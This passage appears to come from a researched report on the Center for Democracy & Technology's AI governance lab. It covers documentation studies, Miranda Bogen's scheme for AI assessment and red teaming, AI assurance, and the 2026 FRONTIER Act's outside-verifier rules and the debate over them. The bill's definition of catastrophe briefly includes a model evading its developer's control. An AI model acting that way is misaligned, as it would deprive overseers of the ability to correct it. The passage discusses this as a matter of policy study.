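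Bogen had also complained at Brookings that developers kept poor records. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (September 2024), Winecoff and Bogen examined whether better records help. They analyzed 37 proposed formats for documenting data, models and systems, along with 22 studies of documentation in use. Documentation could in theory inform later users, help teams work together, prompt ethical reflection and improve development in general. But they found little direct evidence that it leads to better governance, and only eight of the 37 proposals came with empirical evidence.

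The findings on ethical reflection were mixed. In one study, people with documentation for a data set were more likely to raise ethical concerns unprompted. People without it often recognized similar concerns once the researcher asked, and both groups struggled to plan what to do about them.

Winecoff and Bogen traced much of the trouble to incentives. The engineers who write documentation are often not the people who need it, and writing it does little to help them get promoted. Under time pressure, some copy text from the records of a different system. Fewer than 30% of public model cards, the summaries that developers publish with their models, include evaluation results. Automation could save time, but software cannot easily record why a team made a decision. Someone must write those reasons by hand, so they are the part most likely to go out of date, although they are often crucial for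 judging harm. For CDT's edition, Winecoff and Bogen also drew on a workshop CDT held in June. They advised organizations to be realistic about how much documentation they can maintain, put essential details first, and check regularly whether the documentation serves its purpose.

CDT also credits the lab with proposals for improving empirical research on generative AI. These probably include *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), published in August with contributions from Bogen, Bankston and Winecoff. It discusses ways to give researchers access to data on how people use AI systems. An outsider can test how a chatbot responds to a question about voting, but only the company's records show how many people ask it.

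### Work with outside bodies

In an email apparently sent in late 2024, CDT listed the lab as part of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organizations convened by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The lab was also active in the Partnership on AI and in MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. It was also contributing to the EU code of practice, which concerns the duties of general-purpose AI developers under the AI Act.

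The best-documented case is a one-hour roundtable for members of the Partnership on AI, which CDT's *PAI Partner Roundtable* (2024) announced for May 30. Bogen was to present her guide alongside the Partnership's new guidelines on demographic data. The event was a chance to reach the Partnership's members directly, including AI companies. But two of the other three speakers, Eliza McCullough of the Partnership and Janet Haven of Data & Society, had already given Bogen feedback on the guide, so their interest does not show that the guide had reached a new audience.

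CDT also tried to influence NIST from outside. In March 2024, CDT and Data & Society led a group of organizations in asking the Secretary of Commerce to clarify that NIST should keep a broad view of "AI safety" that covers the whole range of harms from algorithms.

These activities gave the lab a chance to be heard, but CDT's accounts from 2024 contain no evidence of influence, such as a clause in the EU code that followed the lab's proposal or a company that changed its bias tests because of the guide. The American institute behind the consortium also soon changed direction. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety", which CDT had tried to keep broad in meaning.

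## Auditing and outside assessment, 2025 to 2026

Auditing was one of the lab's launch topics. By January 2025, lawmakers had proposed or passed many laws calling for audits, impact assessments and other checks on AI systems, and people often used these terms interchangeably. Bogen argued in *Assessing AI* (2025) that this confusion was harmful because exercises with the same name can have different purposes.

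In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. A developer looking for unforeseen harms needs a varied group of testers who are free to use the system as people would in real life. To test whether one safeguard works, it may do better with specialists who know how to provoke the behavior that the safeguard is meant to prevent, ideally with a fixed definition of failure.

Bogen distinguished four broad purposes of assessment: learning about a system's risks, judging whether its safeguards are adequate, informing other people, and changing what a company does. An assessor's purpose should determine how broad a question to ask and how independent of the company to be. The two choices are separate, since a company's own staff can ask a very broad question and an outsider a very narrow one.

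### Applying the scheme to a hiring test

Bogen's four levels of scope would apply roughly as follows to the game with red and green dots from CDT's 2020 hiring report:

| Scope | What the assessor does | What this can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Watches people with many kinds of disability play, and asks about any problems | Unexpected problems, such as players who cannot tell the dots apart | How common each problem is |
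| Structured | Works through a list of known harms, such as discrimination and misuse of data | Whether the vendor has dealt with each harm on the list | Harms that are not on the list |
| Focused | Studies the exclusion of disabled applicants, using pass rates, observation and interviews | How the game excludes people, and what might fix it | Other harms, such as racial bias |
| Specific | Divides the pass rate of disabled applicants by that of other applicants | Whether the ratio meets a set threshold | Anything the ratio does not register |

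In CDT's hypothetical example, the game passed this last kind of test even though it shut out ten applicants. The narrow test is still useful because a regulator can order a vendor to withdraw a product whose ratio is below 80%, whereas interviews provide no such threshold. Critics also say that exploratory work lacks rigor, and a company that runs it can avoid the topics most damaging to its products. Bogen therefore valued specific tests because they can motivate action, but did not want them to replace broader inquiry.

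Independence involves a similar trade-off. The vendor's own staff can inspect the scoring software and change the game before anyone buys it, but the vendor decides what they examine and whether outsiders see the results. An auditor with little stake in the outcome makes the findings more credible, although a contract with the vendor may limit the questions the auditor can ask. Researchers with no ties to the vendor can ask and publish what they like, but without access to its records they might have to recruit their own players and would not learn how real applicants scored.

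Bogen asked assessors to disclose their methods and the version of the system they examined, and to decide before a test what result would cause concern. Otherwise they could choose a threshold that the system happens to meet. *Assessing AI* draws on existing research and laws, and does not test whether assessments designed this way reduce harm.

### Assurance and safety training

The lab next looked at the people who carry out these checks. *Going pro* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) is about AI assurance, the work of measuring and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. CDT and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, published the study in July 2025. It draws on interviews with 15 people with experience in auditing, model evaluation, technical standards or training.

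The interviewees broadly agreed that an assurance professional needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and risk management experience. They disagreed about how much of each is needed and who should certify people. Some welcomed standards for making the work consistent, while others found that standards limited what they could examine. Groves and colleagues recommended modular certification, so that someone who audits lending systems could qualify separately from someone who audits social media. They did not expect certification alone to solve the field's problems.

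Regulation had driven much of the demand for assurance, and governments were turning against regulation. Groves and colleagues therefore advised the field to show clients how assurance helps their business as well as how it makes them accountable. The fifteen interviews can show disagreements within a new field, but not how common each view is.

*Going pro* also defines independence more strictly than is common in much of the policy debate. A company that checks itself performs a first-party assessment. An auditor under contract to the company performs a second-party assessment, and only a reviewer with no such contract counts as a third party. The distinction can blur in practice, and policymakers often use "third-party assessment" for any check by an outside body.

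Outside assessors also need to know how a developer tried to make its model safe. In describing the lab's work in 2025, CDT said it had pressed for more visibility into safety training, including model specifications (statements of how a model should behave), training data and evaluation processes. An outsider can learn from a chatbot's answers that it refuses a dangerous request, and with the specification can also check whether the model behaves as its developer intended.

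During this period the lab expanded its agenda to AI agents and to personalized assistants that remember what users tell them. In January 2026 CDT published *Risky Business*, a paper on how AI companies' need for revenue may affect their products. CDT's *The India AI Impact Summit, New AI Developments, and More* explains that advertising, for instance, rewards companies for keeping people engaged and collecting more data about them. An audit of a single model could miss these incentives.

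### What the FRONTIER Act would require

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would make outside assessment compulsory for the biggest AI developers. It sets duties by size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives these tiers, each of which adds to the duties of the one before:

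| Tier | Which developers qualify | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Those that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit |
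| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over 36 months | Retain a licensed outside verifier |

A company that kept every model below 10²⁶ operations would have none of these duties, however much it spent. Bogen had warned about this kind of gap at Brookings in 2023.

The Commerce Department would license the verifiers, which the bill calls independent verification organizations. A verifier could see a developer's unredacted records at any time. It would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed in a specified way, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by evading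 its developer's control.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination or 90 days, renewable, after a full written finding. A developer that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed it in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. That month Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, reported that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act on AI before the midterm elections. After the elections, Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argued that her party could not wait until 2028 to deliver AI rules. If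 the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The case for outside audits

Supporters of these audits argue that developers have good reasons to keep some details of their security and safeguards confidential, but that outsiders have little reason to trust a company's account of its own safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed the solution used in financial markets, where independent auditors examine confidential records and publish their conclusions.

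They wanted auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm before its release and a test of one model reveals little about who decides to release it. They proposed four levels of assurance. At the first, which is the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. The second, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access and less trust in the company's statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to audit at the top two levels.

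The FRONTIER Act's supporters made related arguments. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment expected federal third-party evaluation to give the government insight into how companies use their models internally, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, liked the bill's flexibility because verifiers could change their methods as models changed, and Congress would not have to legislate technical standards that would soon be out of date.

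Fathom, a nonprofit that helped develop the idea of licensed verifiers, compares the verifiers' work to a crash test. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom representative argued that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to reveal. Some advocates have a stake in whether audits become mandatory. Contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work at Fathom and at organizations that already evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and mandatory audits could give such organizations a larger role. That is a reason to look closely at how a law would keep assessors independent, though it does not refute the advocates' argument about secrecy.

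### Bogen's objections and the replies

On September 15, 2026, CDT published two companion pieces by Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, they accepted that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and notice risks that a company's own reviewers miss, but warned that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend and that there is little agreement among experts about which risks matter most.

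They also worried about capture, in which assessors come to serve the companies they are supposed to check, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would hire its own verifier, making the verifier a second party as *Going pro* uses the term. A strict verifier might lose a client to a lenient one. Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimates a danger loses its own money. But insurance protects less well against harms that rarely lead to a claim. A rejected applicant, for example, may never learn that a faulty test was the reason.

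The bill includes measures to limit capture. Verifiers would need a federal license and could not materially misrepresent their findings, and Congress's audit agency would report every year on whether they remained independent of the industry. A forum analysis of the bill, *Congress moves at tech pace*, treats the yearly report as a lesson from finance. Brundage and colleagues would go further. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and they call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

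Another concern in the September work was "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from competitors. If every developer had to pay for an expensive assessment, start-ups might be unable to enter the market. A supporter of the FRONTIER Act, quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, responded that the Act spares smaller companies because it ties its duties to very large investments. This answers the concern well for the verifier requirement, which would apply only to the biggest developers.

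Bogen and her co-authors thought industry proposals might leave out harms to civil rights and liberties because they mostly addressed catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act has the same limit. If a very large developer's model wrongly rejected 100,000 disabled job applicants, that alone would not meet the bill's definition of a catastrophe, and the verifier would have no duty to look for it. Other laws could still apply, since the bill preserves general laws and state rules on how employers and other users deploy AI. Brundage and colleagues proposed a broader scope that includes unreliable behavior and social harms such as addiction to AI, although their summary does not list discrimination as a separate category.

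Audits aimed at discrimination can still fail. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites New York City's 2021 law on hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Bogen had seen a similar weakness in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms. Auditors who find problems must suggest improvements, but the law does not specify how a platform should address particular risks, so she doubted that the audits would lead to suitable fixes.

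Bogen argued more broadly that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", citing the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. *Assessing AI* describes several ways to attach consequences to a finding, including fines, bans on selling a system that fails a test, and evidence that injured people can use in court.

Supporters of verification largely accept this. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* calls for "a real mechanism to stop a dangerous deployment" and compares several versions. An earlier draft bill from Obernolte and Trahan would have let attorneys general ask a court to intervene. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block or deter the release of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, while OpenAI proposed a mainly advisory role for government. Brundage and colleagues would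 add pressure through government purchasing, insurance, and a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

The remaining dispute is about when those powers should apply. The FRONTIER Act would allow emergency orders only when a catastrophe is imminent. Developers could also be fined for breaking the bill's rules or their own safety frameworks, but the official summary mentions no power to block a model if a verifier finds its safeguards inadequate and the danger is not imminent. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that developers would make the first decision on releasing a risky model, despite their strong incentive to release it.

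ARI also criticized the bill for permanently preventing states from imposing their own rules on the same subjects. California was already considering such rules. In late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast reported that the state's governor was seeking action within 30 days on proposals for outside oversight of large developers and state powers to shut down AI systems in an emergency.

### The lab's staff in late 2026

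Bogen still led the lab as its founding director in November 2026, and Broadband Breakfast also listed her as chief technologist. On December 1 she was due to speak on a Washington panel about AI and catastrophic risk, alongside a representative of OpenAI, which supported the FRONTIER Act.

The names on the lab's publications changed considerably. Bankston, Winecoff, Chinmay Deshpande, Ruchika Joshi and Evani Radiya-Dixit contributed to *Assessing AI* in January 2025. Gabriel Nicholas and Hannah Quay-de la Vallee, who were on the leadership team in June 2024, did not. Winecoff was still at CDT when *Going pro* came out in July 2025. In January 2026 CDT's newsletter mentioned Joshi's work on AI memory and introduced Sabrina Shih as an AI governance fellow. Bogen was the only member of the 2024 leadership team credited as an author on the September 2026 pieces, but authorship does not establish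 who had left. It is also unclear whether the four original outside advisers still had a role.
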